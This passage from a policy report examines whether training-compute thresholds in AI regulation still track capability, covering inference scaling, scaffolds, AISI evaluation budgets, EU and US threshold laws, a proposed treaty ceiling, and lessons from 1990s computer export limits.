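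Search explores many partial solutions and drops the poor ones. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), gives the example of AlphaGo Zero. Its final network was rated 3,055 without search, which is professional level, and 5,185 with search. The best human players are rated in the low 3,000s.

The software around a model, often called a scaffold or harness, also matters. It can give the model a web browser, run the code it writes, save its notes and return error messages so that it can try again. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep connects a language model to a code browser and a debugger. According to Goemans and colleagues, it was the first language-model agent to discover a zero-day, a software flaw that defenders don't yet know about. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on a competition in abstract reasoning, describes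 loops in which software repeatedly uses feedback to improve an answer as the defining theme of the year. Some competitors built these loops around commercial models they could not retrain.

### How much training the extra computation replaces

In early 2025, Pistillo and Villalobos estimated that a developer who uses 100 to 1,000 times as much compute per request can get the same performance with about 100 times less training compute. Beyond that point, more compute per request doesn't improve most abilities, but it continues to improve mathematics and programming. For these, using 100,000 to 1,000,000 times as much compute per request can make up for 1,000 to 10,000 times less training compute.

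Ord gives a similar rate, estimating that a tenfold increase in inference compute improves performance as much as a 3- to 10-fold increase in pre-training compute. The agreement is limited evidence for the rate, because both estimates rely mainly on one study that Epoch AI published in 2023, before reasoning models existed.

The range also widens quickly over several orders of magnitude. Ord suggests that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might perform like one trained with 10^27 if it used 10,000 times more inference compute. Applying the 3-to-10 range four times, once for each tenfold increase in inference compute, gives anything from 8 × 10^25 to 10^28 FLOP. Pistillo and Villalobos expect most abilities to level off before inference compute has grown by a factor of 10,000, so the example suits mathematics and programming better than general ability.

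More recent comparisons involve particular models and don't establish a general rate for trading training compute against inference compute. *The Inference Gap*, a 2026 conference poster by Caparelli Piochi, cites smaller models that reasoned at length and beat models 14 times larger running at ordinary settings. Goemans and colleagues mention a version of Alibaba's Qwen with 4 billion parameters that matched OpenAI's o3-mini after researchers combined many of its attempts. They also report that DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. These models differ in much besides inference compute, so the comparisons show that the trade is possible but not how much inference compute it requires.

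### Cheap for a few questions, expensive for millions

Suppose a model with 70 billion parameters took 10^24 FLOP to train. At two operations per parameter per token, writing a 1,000-token answer takes 2 × 70 billion × 1,000, or about 1.4 × 10^14 FLOP. If the model uses a thousand times as much compute per answer, each answer takes 1.4 × 10^17 FLOP. About 7 million such answers use as much compute as the whole training run.

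Each of these long answers costs about 18 cents on an H100 at $1.80 an hour, running at 40% of its top speed. Chips usually run less efficiently when they generate text than in training, so the real cost could be several times higher. Training a model with 100 times as much compute, 10^26 FLOP, would cost about $126 million at the same rates. If Pistillo and Villalobos's general exchange rate holds, someone with 1,000 hard questions could get answers from the smaller model that are about as good as the larger model's for about $180.

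For a company that serves the public, the extra inference soon uses more compute than the training it replaces. The larger training run would need another 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP, about as much as 700 million of the long answers. At 100 million questions a day, the company would use up that saving in a week.

Extra inference is therefore a poor way to keep a mass-market product below a threshold, and Pistillo and Villalobos accept that this loophole may cause less trouble than expected. But the people regulators fear most may need only a few good answers. Ord argues that a thief who wanted to serve a stolen model to millions of customers would still have to pay for the inference, but one who wanted help with a biological weapon could afford to spend heavily on a few tasks.

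### Hacking tests at different token budgets

The best measurements of how a larger inference budget affects performance come from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests leading models. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on five benchmarks with 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, 10 to 1,000 times the usual allowance. When a conversation grew too long, the model replaced the older parts with a summary. It could submit up to 999 answers to each task, and in half the runs the software told it whether each answer was right.

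Larger budgets substantially raised scores in mathematics and programming, and on a set of expert-level academic questions. On a medical benchmark, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra compute helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an attack.

AISI estimates time horizons for hacking. A model's horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the leading models have a horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. AISI had found that horizons measured with the smaller budget doubled every 4.7 months. At that pace, a sevenfold increase takes about 13 months, so a tester using the smaller budget could underestimate a model by more than a year of progress.

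Newer models also make better use of extra tokens. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. A regulator who always tested with the same small budget would therefore underestimate both how capable models are and how fast they are improving. AISI says it capped the budget at 2.5 million tokens because, without the cap, the models succeeded so often that it couldn't calculate a horizon.

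AISI also tested seven models on simulated computer networks, one of which takes 32 steps to break into completely. Raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59%. The gains showed no sign of levelling off and required no technical skill from the operator. In a later AISI test, Anthropic's Mythos Preview was also still improving when it reached the 100-million-token limit. Each further gain does take more tokens, however. In AISI's smaller hacking tasks, each doubling of the limit added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

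These budgets are tiny compared with a training run. For the 70-billion-parameter model above, 100 million tokens take at most about 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly a millionth of the EU threshold.

The software in the hacking tests helped the models by signaling when they had succeeded. A real attacker usually gets that feedback too. But a novice trying to make a pathogen may have to wait weeks to learn whether a step worked, so the hacking results probably overstate how much extra tokens would help with that task.

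### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

Better software around a model can raise its score while using less compute. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games that come without instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for the model with two software set-ups. The standard set-up is the same for every company's models, and the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The other uses OpenAI-designed features that preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. The table gives the score and cost of each run.

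| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Set-up with OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

With OpenAI's features, the best score rose from the standard set-up's 62.7% to 99.9%, while the cost fell by more than a quarter. On games that both set-ups solved at the same effort level, the one with OpenAI's features used 49% fewer tokens in total. Even with reasoning switched off, it beat the standard set-up's best result by 34 points.

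If cost is a fair guide to compute, a regulator who ranked these eight runs by compute would get the order almost backwards. Measuring inference compute would therefore have missed the most important change.

A capability score also means little unless readers know which set-up produced it. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the 99.9% figure. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people compared it with 7.8% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, although that score came from the standard set-up. TNW admits that its own coverage made the same mistake. The like-for-like figure, 62.7%, is still a very large improvement on 7.8%.

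### Gains that don't come from the model

Goemans and colleagues at Google DeepMind and GovAI call these effects "non-model gains". Inference gain comes from using more computation per task. Systems gain comes from scaffolds, tools, better prompts and fine-tuning for a narrow use. Asset gain comes from combining a model with something its developer never had, such as classified data on software flaws or a military's knowledge of stealth technology.

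Goemans and colleagues argue that a developer can't find all these gains by testing a model before release. A good scaffold costs little compared with pre-training, and anyone can copy it once the method is published. They mention a Chinese state-sponsored group that built a complex system around Anthropic's Claude Code in autumn 2025. Asset gain is even harder to anticipate, because the developer can't test with data it isn't allowed to see. They cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pre-training compute would, though they admit that nobody outside can estimate the effect of secret assets.

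One objection is that the base model still limits what any scaffold can do. Goemans and colleagues concede that the most impressive systems, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier. But they argue that even if the best models stay ahead, more and more people will be able to reach a dangerous level of capability with ordinary ones.

Both points seem right, but they bear on different uses of a compute threshold. For early warning, the largest models are still the ones to examine, because scaffolds and extra tokens improve them too. Training compute becomes less useful for tracking every model that can do a particular dangerous thing as software improves each year. Goemans and colleagues want to keep rules based on the model and add other kinds of oversight.

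### Whether dangerous inference needs a large cluster

Defenders of compute rules can answer that heavy inference also takes many chips. Barnett suggests that if dangerous results require a lot of inference compute, they may be possible only on large clusters that inspectors already monitor.

How hard it is to hide the compute spent using a model depends on the danger. AISI finds that the number of tokens a task needs grows roughly in line with the time it would take a person, and that a week's work takes billions. A company that wanted the 70-billion-parameter model to do the weekly work of 10,000 researchers, at a billion tokens each, would need about 5,900 H100s at 40% utilisation, which would be hard to hide from an inspector. But a single hacking attempt using 100 million tokens would take one H100 only about ten hours at the same utilisation.

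Barnett also notes that a model trained on 10,000 to 100,000 chips can run on just a few. Ord points out that inference is easier to spread over several sites, because it doesn't need one huge data centre. Monitoring large clusters could therefore reveal an attempt to automate a whole field of research, but not a handful of attacks that each use a lot of compute.

Another reply is that heavy inference depends on reasoning training, which the European Commission's rules probably already count. Ord agrees that inference during training counts as training compute. This closes part of the gap, and will close more as reinforcement learning takes a larger share of compute. But reasoning training can take little compute relative to what it makes possible. Caparelli Piochi puts DeepSeek-R1's training compute at about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, well under the EU threshold, and notes that the model matched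 the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. Once such a model exists, users can increase the number of tokens or improve the software without further training.

### Proposals to add inference to the rule

Pistillo and Villalobos would convert extra inference into training compute and add it to the count. By their estimate, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP normally needs about 10^11 FLOP per token. If its developer uses 1,000 times more, they would treat the model as though it had taken 100 times more training compute, or 10^26 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold. (Their example describes an increase from 10^11 to 10^15 as three orders of magnitude, but it is four.)

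Customers can increase the amount of inference a model does long after its release, so the model's legal status would depend on what they do. If the regulator instead assumed that every reasoning model might get the hundredfold benefit, the EU threshold for these models would fall to 10^23 FLOP. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that hundreds of models exceed that figure. For mathematics and programming, the threshold would have to be 10 to 100 times lower still.

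Ord considers a simpler version that would apply a lower threshold, such as 10^24 FLOP of pre-training, to models whose post-training prepares them for heavy inference. The developer knows the amount of pre-training compute and the kind of post-training when training ends, and an auditor could check both in the training records. The rule would cover DeepSeek-R1 but would not reflect later gains from scaffolds. Ord also warns that it would lose some of the clarity that makes current thresholds practical.

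Another option, proposed by Caparelli Piochi, is to require developers to state the largest reasoning budget a customer can set for one call to the model, and to test for dangerous capabilities at that budget. But a limit per call does little to limit the total, because an agent may make hundreds of calls for one task. Caparelli Piochi recognises this and argues that the total for such agents can far exceed the compute used for training. This is possible across all users, but a single task would have to be enormous to exceed it, because a 10^24 FLOP training run uses as much compute as 7 million of the long answers above.

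Testing models at large inference budgets is the most useful part of the proposal, and it doesn't require measuring how much inference anyone uses. According to Ord, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models already requires developers to take inference compute into account. The practical difficulty is choosing a budget. AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking whether a model keeps solving harder tasks as the budget grows. Goemans and colleagues suggest basing the choice on what an attacker with given resources could get out of the model in a given time.

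### Whether inference can be counted and proven

Cloud providers already count tokens in order to bill customers. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference, using evidence from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. The ones that bear most directly on proving a count are:

| Method | What it would provide | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Token counts for each request | The provider's own record of use | Available now |
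| Attestation from secure hardware | Evidence of which model ran, and on what | 2 to 3 years |
| A certificate for each answer | A link between the input, the model and the answer | 5 to 10 years |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Proof of the computation without revealing the model | 5 to 10 years |
| Energy readings for each request | An independent check on the compute used | Speculative |

"Available now" means only that companies sell a product with the necessary technology, not that the product would withstand cheating. Ansari assigned the ratings alone. A second person independently rated seven of the 20 methods, agreeing with Ansari on five and rating the other two one step more cautiously.

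To turn a token count into FLOP, a regulator also needs the number of parameters the model uses for each token, which the provider could report in confidence. The regulator would then rely on the provider for both numbers. Secure hardware could reduce that dependence, but Ansari found that none of the four companies offers it through the interfaces customers use to reach their models. Zero-knowledge proofs of inference exist for small models, but for frontier models they take far too much time and compute to be commercially practical.

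Even a perfect record of every request would not show how much compute one person had devoted to one goal, because customers can open several accounts or use several providers. Heavy use also might not look suspicious. According to Ansari, Anthropic's lowest-numbered customer tier allows 30,000 input tokens a minute, or 43 million a day, and the highest allows up to 10 million a minute. A customer in the highest tier could send 100 million tokens, equal to AISI's largest hacking budget, in ten minutes. Goemans and colleagues doubt that misuse would require enough inference to stand out to a cloud provider. They think a spike in use would be more informative alongside other evidence, such as a classifier's warning about the content.

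Metering fails completely when people run an open-weight model on their own chips, because there is no provider to keep the record. It also fails against a government that runs the data centre. Ansari finds none of the 20 methods adequate against a deployer with a state's resources.

A treaty that capped training compute could therefore not rely on an inference meter to prevent harm from models trained below the cap. The regime Barnett describes would let states keep running existing models, on the assumption that those models are not catastrophically dangerous. In AISI's tests, models' hacking results were still improving at the largest budgets tried. The treaty's drafters would therefore have to test that assumption with the budgets and tools available to a state, and lower the cap if the assumption proved false.

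## Deciding what crossing the threshold triggers and when to move it

Training compute is an inexact measure of capability, even after correcting for better algorithms, distillation, fine-tuning and inference, so every threshold will misclassify some models. How much these errors matter depends on what crossing the threshold triggers.

### What each mistake costs

When a filter catches a harmless model, the developer pays for unnecessary testing. Suppose a full set of tests costs $2 million, an untested dangerous model does $1 billion of damage on average, and testing would prevent half of that damage. Testing is then worthwhile for any model with more than a 0.4% chance of being dangerous, so a regulator could accept a filter that catches 99 harmless models for every dangerous one.

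When a ceiling stops a harmless model, society loses that model's benefits. But a single dangerous model under the ceiling can defeat the ceiling's purpose. If developers train 100 models just under a ceiling and each has an independent 1% chance of being dangerous, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them is. Reducing that to 1% would require each model's chance to be about 0.01%.

Such a low rate requires a very wide margin. By the earlier estimate, a tenfold margin still leaves about 6% of the models just under the threshold with the skill. If the efficiency of models follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, reducing that share to 0.01% requires a margin of about 220-fold. For a skill that an average model acquires at 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would have to be about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, only about 1.5 times the compute used for GPT-3. This is a rough guide at best, because nobody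 has data on enough models to know how common such extreme outliers are.

### What the current filters trigger

The laws in force all use compute as a filter. None of them requires a developer to get permission before training a large model.

| Rule | Threshold | Second criterion | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | None, but the Commission can designate models below the threshold | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Enforceable since August 2, 2026 |
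| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | None | Report training plans, security measures and safety test results to the government | Revoked January 20, 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Annual revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, report critical safety incidents | In force since January 1, 2026 |
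| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Annual revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Similar to California's, with incidents reported within 72 hours | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

The EU has the lowest general threshold and the most ways to correct a mistake. Under *Article 51*, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities". The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument.

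The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. *Recital 111* mentions the quality and size of the training data as evidence for this, and the European Commission's FAQ adds that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. This power could cover a model like DeepSeek-V3, which beat Llama 3.1 405B with less than a tenth of the compute. But the Commission first has to find such models itself, because developers don't have to notify it about models below the threshold.

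*EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing and require a provider to reduce risks. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. Models that were on the market before August 2025, such as Llama 3.1 405B, have until August 2027 to comply.

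President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* calls the first living example of a compute threshold, required much less. Companies only had to tell the government what they were training, how they protected the model's weights and how the model did in safety tests. When Biden signed the order in October 2023, no known model had crossed its general threshold of 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

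California's law has two levels of requirements. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer" and must publish certain information when releasing it. Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The maximum penalty for a violation is $1 million, which is small for a company of that size. The law depends more on publicity and whistleblower protection than on penalties.

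A false positive places little burden on a developer under any of these rules, so the American thresholds look high. A state that requires only a published framework and incident reports could require the same of developers at 10^25 operations without much burden, especially since the revenue test already spares small firms the heavier duties.

### A treaty with a ceiling

The most detailed proposal for a ceiling is a draft treaty that Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI published in 2025. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training above 10^23 FLOP on existing models. Developers would have to declare runs above 10^22 FLOP and accept monitoring. Owners of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, would have to move them to monitored data centres.

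The proposed ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is a tenth of the EU threshold and less than a third of the compute used to pre-train DeepSeek-V3. That is severe, but roughly what the calculation above implies for a skill that an average model acquires at 10^26 FLOP. The limit on clusters is consistent with this ceiling, since 16 H100s running at 40% utilisation would need about five years to perform 10^24 FLOP.

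Better algorithms would undo this quite quickly. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, the ceiling would have to drop to about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP after two years to stay equally strict, and an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could perform that many operations in under seven months. If it fell 16-fold a year, the ceiling would have to drop to 3.9 × 10^21 FLOP, which the same chips could perform in about a week.

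The draft treaty therefore also restricts research that makes training more efficient or easier to spread over many sites. Barnett, who also works at MIRI, expects governments to need some such restriction if they want to hold AI back for more than a few months, and considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse. States can't make people forget a training method, though with enough political will they can remove chips from hidden facilities.

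Barnett suggests tracking AI researchers and interviewing them regularly. Few people can advance the most capable AI, so other governments might notice if many of them disappeared into a secret programme. But researchers could move to a country that doesn't cooperate, and a state might refuse to open its classified programmes even if it had nothing to hide. If AI systems learned to do the research, restricting human researchers would achieve much less.

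Deciding which research to ban would also be hard. Barnett wants the restrictions to cover only work that increases general capabilities, but leaves their exact scope open. A better optimiser for a weather model may work for a language model too. Techniques that would undermine the ceiling also reduce the energy used to train harmless models and let universities train their own. And a ban on publishing such techniques would give an advantage to any state that kept working on them in secret.

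Another objection is that a ceiling treats compute as if it were the danger, whereas *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* argues that crossing a threshold should only trigger further scrutiny. States expecting a treaty might also stockpile chips beforehand, as Barnett acknowledges. If the treaty later collapsed, they could use those chips to train models far above the old ceiling within a few months. The treaty would also require evidence that no state had carried out a hidden run, which is the least reliable part of verification.

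The best argument for a ceiling is that a filter relies on testing a model after training, when it may be too late. As Barnett notes, a government can't easily prove to a rival that it has deleted every copy of a dangerous model, and any remaining copy could run on a small cluster. A ceiling might be worth the large loss of useful AI if one undetected model could cause an irreversible catastrophe, though it looks far too strict if the likely harms are serious but recoverable. The disagreement is mostly about how bad the worst case is, which compute data can't settle.

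Even someone who expects catastrophe has to compare a ceiling on training compute that works with one that states evade. The ceiling's benefit depends on enforcing limits on chips, training and research together, because a failure in any one weakens the other two.

### Two reasons to move a filter, in opposite directions

A regulator with a fixed number of staff has a reason to raise the threshold, because more models cross it every year. In April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and two with more than 10^26. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 (90% range 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 (90% range 45 to 148).

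The forecast is based on the assumption that the total compute available for AI will grow by about 4.1 times a year. Of that total, 30–40% is allocated to training models that developers release, and divided among runs of different sizes in the same proportions as in 2017–2023. In 2023, for example, about 90% of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest. The result depends heavily on the largest run's share of the total. If it takes half, few other developers can train at that scale, but if it takes 5%, there could be as many as 20.

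The forecast could be higher or lower than the number of models the EU will have to regulate. Kumar and Manning used a database of notable models, which misses some ordinary ones, so more models may exceed the threshold than they forecast. But the database also includes image generators, which the Act may not cover, and models that developers offer only outside Europe.

Raising the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP would therefore cut the number of models covered at the end of 2028 by only about half, and that number would keep growing. It would also exempt every model between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP while better algorithms are making models trained with that much compute more capable, which is a reason to lower the threshold instead.

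The AI Act doesn't resolve this conflict. *Article 51* requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, citing better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons. It sets no deadline and doesn't specify whether to raise or lower the threshold. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a model poses systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. By that definition, a model that was among the best in 2023 may no longer qualify, even though it can do as much harm as before. This reading supports raising the threshold as the frontier advances.

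### Fixed, frontier-relative and capability-based thresholds

A frontier-relative threshold moves automatically with the largest training run. Kumar and Manning considered one that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. Their median forecast is 14 to 16 new models covered each year through 2028, with a 90% range of 6 to 35. A regulator could hire staff for that workload with some confidence.

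The price of a steady workload is that dangerous skills escape sooner. Suppose a skill first appears in the largest model of its day, the largest run grows by a factor of h each year, and the compute needed for the skill falls by a factor of g. A model with the skill can then fit under the threshold after:

t = ln 10 ÷ ln(g × h)

If h is 4.5 and g is 3, the frontier-relative threshold would last about 11 months. A fixed threshold set at a tenth of the same model's compute would last 2.1 years. If g is 16, the frontier-relative threshold would last only 6.5 months.

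Setting the threshold at a tenth of the largest training run so far makes one company's legal duties depend on how much compute its rivals use. If the largest run took 2 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 2 × 10^25, and a model trained with 5 × 10^25 would be covered. If a rival then trained a model with 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would rise to 10^26 and the smaller model would no longer be covered, though it would be no safer. Developers also keep many of their compute figures secret, so the regulator would have to collect them and publish the current threshold.

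The Biden administration tried a partly relative threshold in its AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025, which would have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The threshold would have risen if somebody released an open-weight model trained with more compute, since restricting exports of a model weaker than one anyone can download would achieve little. The Trump administration dropped the framework in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

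One of the studies in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, prepared for the Commission's research centre, bases a capability threshold on combined scores from benchmarks such as MMLU-Pro and a set of difficult science questions. Principal components analysis, a statistical method, finds the factor that best explains the differences between models and weights each benchmark accordingly. The regulator then chooses a reference model, and any model that scores above it counts as having high-impact capabilities.

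A threshold based on a general capability score would catch an efficient model like DeepSeek-V3 that a compute threshold misses, and it wouldn't need correcting every time algorithms improved. But it shares the weaknesses of all capability tests, and a general score is little help in identifying a model that is weak overall but very good at hacking.

| Threshold | Known before training? | Effect of bigger budgets | Effect of better algorithms | Main weakness |
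|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed compute | Yes, roughly | Catches more models every year | Misses more capable models | Needs regular revision |
| Frontier-relative compute | Only if the largest run is public | Catches a fairly steady number | Misses more capable models, and sooner | Releases models that are still dangerous |
| Capability score | No | Catches more models every year | Catches more models every year | Depends on good tests and honest effort |

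Two thresholds would serve a regulator better than one. A low, fixed compute threshold could require developers only to declare the model, its compute and any stronger model it learned from. A higher compute threshold, or a capability score above that of a reference model, could trigger full testing. Going by Pistillo and Villalobos's count of developers, declarations would have been manageable at the end of 2024 even with a threshold of 10^24 FLOP. An older European Commission Q&A mentions that further thresholds could be added.

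The regulator should also test a random sample of models below the threshold, because otherwise it can't know how many dangerous ones it is missing. If it tested 59 models and none showed the dangerous skill, it could be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of such models have it, provided the tests are good enough to bring the skill out. A single positive result would be a reason to consider lowering the threshold, and several would be a much stronger reason.

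### The EU's unfinished review

Most of the pressure to change the EU threshold has come from people who want to raise it. Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (July 2025) that France and Germany favoured a higher number to reduce the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio and other experts supported a revision together with a way for developers to rebut the presumption. The Act already lets providers argue that a model is an exception, so they presumably meant an easier way to do this.

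The Commission planned to brief member states that September. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) relayed a report on an internal note, and its headline listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. The Commission had given lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk, among other things.

*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that by April the European Commission had not committed to updating the threshold, although tens of models were expected to cross it within months. The Commission's consolidated text of July 27, 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and enforcement began six days later using that figure.

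The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, without a new law. Parliament and the member states then have three months to object, and can extend that by another three. This is fast for legislation, but if the compute needed for a capability falls 16-fold a year, it halves in three months. The Commission would therefore have to set the new threshold for the conditions it expects when the change takes effect.

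The American mechanisms for updating the threshold are weaker. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, but only the legislature can change them. If Congress passed the federal FRONTIER Act, the threshold could only be raised. Raising it would limit the workload, but regulators could not lower it to cover models that reach the same capability with less compute, even if the evidence supported lowering it.

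### What happened to limits on computer exports

The United States has revised a computing threshold many times before. During the 1990s, it restricted exports of fast computers because they could help other countries design nuclear weapons or break codes. The rules measured a machine's speed in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. From early 1996, exporters needed a licence to sell computers faster than 7,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers in countries such as China, Russia and India, or faster than 2,000 MTOPS to military buyers there.

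Ordinary computers soon caught up. In 1999, Apple advertised its Power Mac G4 desktop as so powerful that the government classed it as a supercomputer. The Clinton administration raised the civilian limit to 12,300 MTOPS, then 20,000, then 28,000, and in January 2001 to 85,000, 12 times the limit five years earlier.

The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, criticised these decisions repeatedly. In 1998 it reported that the study behind the 1996 limits lacked evidence for its claim that such computers were already available worldwide, and that the government had not properly analysed how other countries might use them for military purposes. In 2001 it found the justification for the latest increase inadequate. The government had based the limits mostly on what companies could sell, although a computer of a given speed was just as useful for designing a weapon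 in 2001 as in 1996.

In its December 2000 report, the office went further and called the whole system ineffective. Buyers could link many computers below the limit into one that performed well above it, so experts no longer considered MTOPS a valid measure. The government replaced it with a new formula in 2006.

The parallel with AI is closest for developers who get round a threshold by combining permitted pieces, such as a small model, a stronger teacher and a lot of inference. Once clustering permitted computers worked, no change to the number would have fixed the MTOPS limit. The analogy is weaker for raising the threshold. Export limits could block a sale altogether, so companies lost business to foreign rivals whenever the limit lagged behind the market. A threshold that triggers only reporting and testing costs companies much less, so regulators have less reason to raise it every time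 the market grows.

### Regulating companies instead of models

A law can also apply to a company based on what it spends or earns, and cover everything it develops. Goemans and colleagues call this entity governance. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for it in 2025, partly because some of the most serious risks may come from what a company does internally before it releases a model.

Such a rule would handle several cases that are a problem for compute thresholds. It would cover both GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, regardless of which took more compute, as well as a stronger teacher model that a company never releases. It would also be harder to game, since moving compute from training to inference doesn't change how much a company spends.

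California and New York use revenue to decide which developers have the heavier duties, but most of those duties apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A large company can therefore avoid most of those duties for a model trained with less compute, even if that model is more capable than one above the threshold.

Revenue is also a poor indicator of what a company can build. Safe Superintelligence, an American start-up, raised billions of dollars before it had a product to sell. If it trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, it would be a frontier developer under California law but wouldn't have the duties of a large one. Spending on compute would be a better criterion, and auditors could partly check it against cloud bills and chip purchases.

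A company-based rule misses small firms that distil a strong model and criminals who fine-tune an open-weight one. It can also burden a large company that does nothing dangerous with AI. So it works best alongside a compute threshold, with the company rule covering everything the largest developers do and the threshold covering large models from anyone else.

### Capability tests, reach and cloud providers

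Capability tests have to follow when a model crosses the compute threshold, or identifying the model achieves little. The results also help regulators correct the threshold, because they show whether models near it are becoming more dangerous. But regulators shouldn't end all oversight after a good result. Goemans and colleagues recommend that developers keep monitoring how people use their models and forecast what future techniques might add to the models' capabilities.

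The Commission's researchers have also considered measuring systemic risk by how many people a model reaches. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* reports that this could bring more providers under the rules and require regulators to learn how to monitor harms such as bias and misinformation. Reach is a sensible criterion for harms that grow with the number of users, but it does little to identify a model that could help one person make a weapon.

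Cloud providers can provide an independent check on what developers declare. Executive Order 14110 required the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models. The department proposed a rule in January 2024 but never finalized it.

Enforcement of the EU AI Act has begun, which makes the need for some outside check more pressing. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter from civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories warn that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use and test results. By late November, the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about recent safety incidents, including how many there had been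 and what the companies had changed in response. The models' behavior prompted those questions, and the compute count matters to them only because it determines which developers must answer the Commission under the rules on systemic risk.
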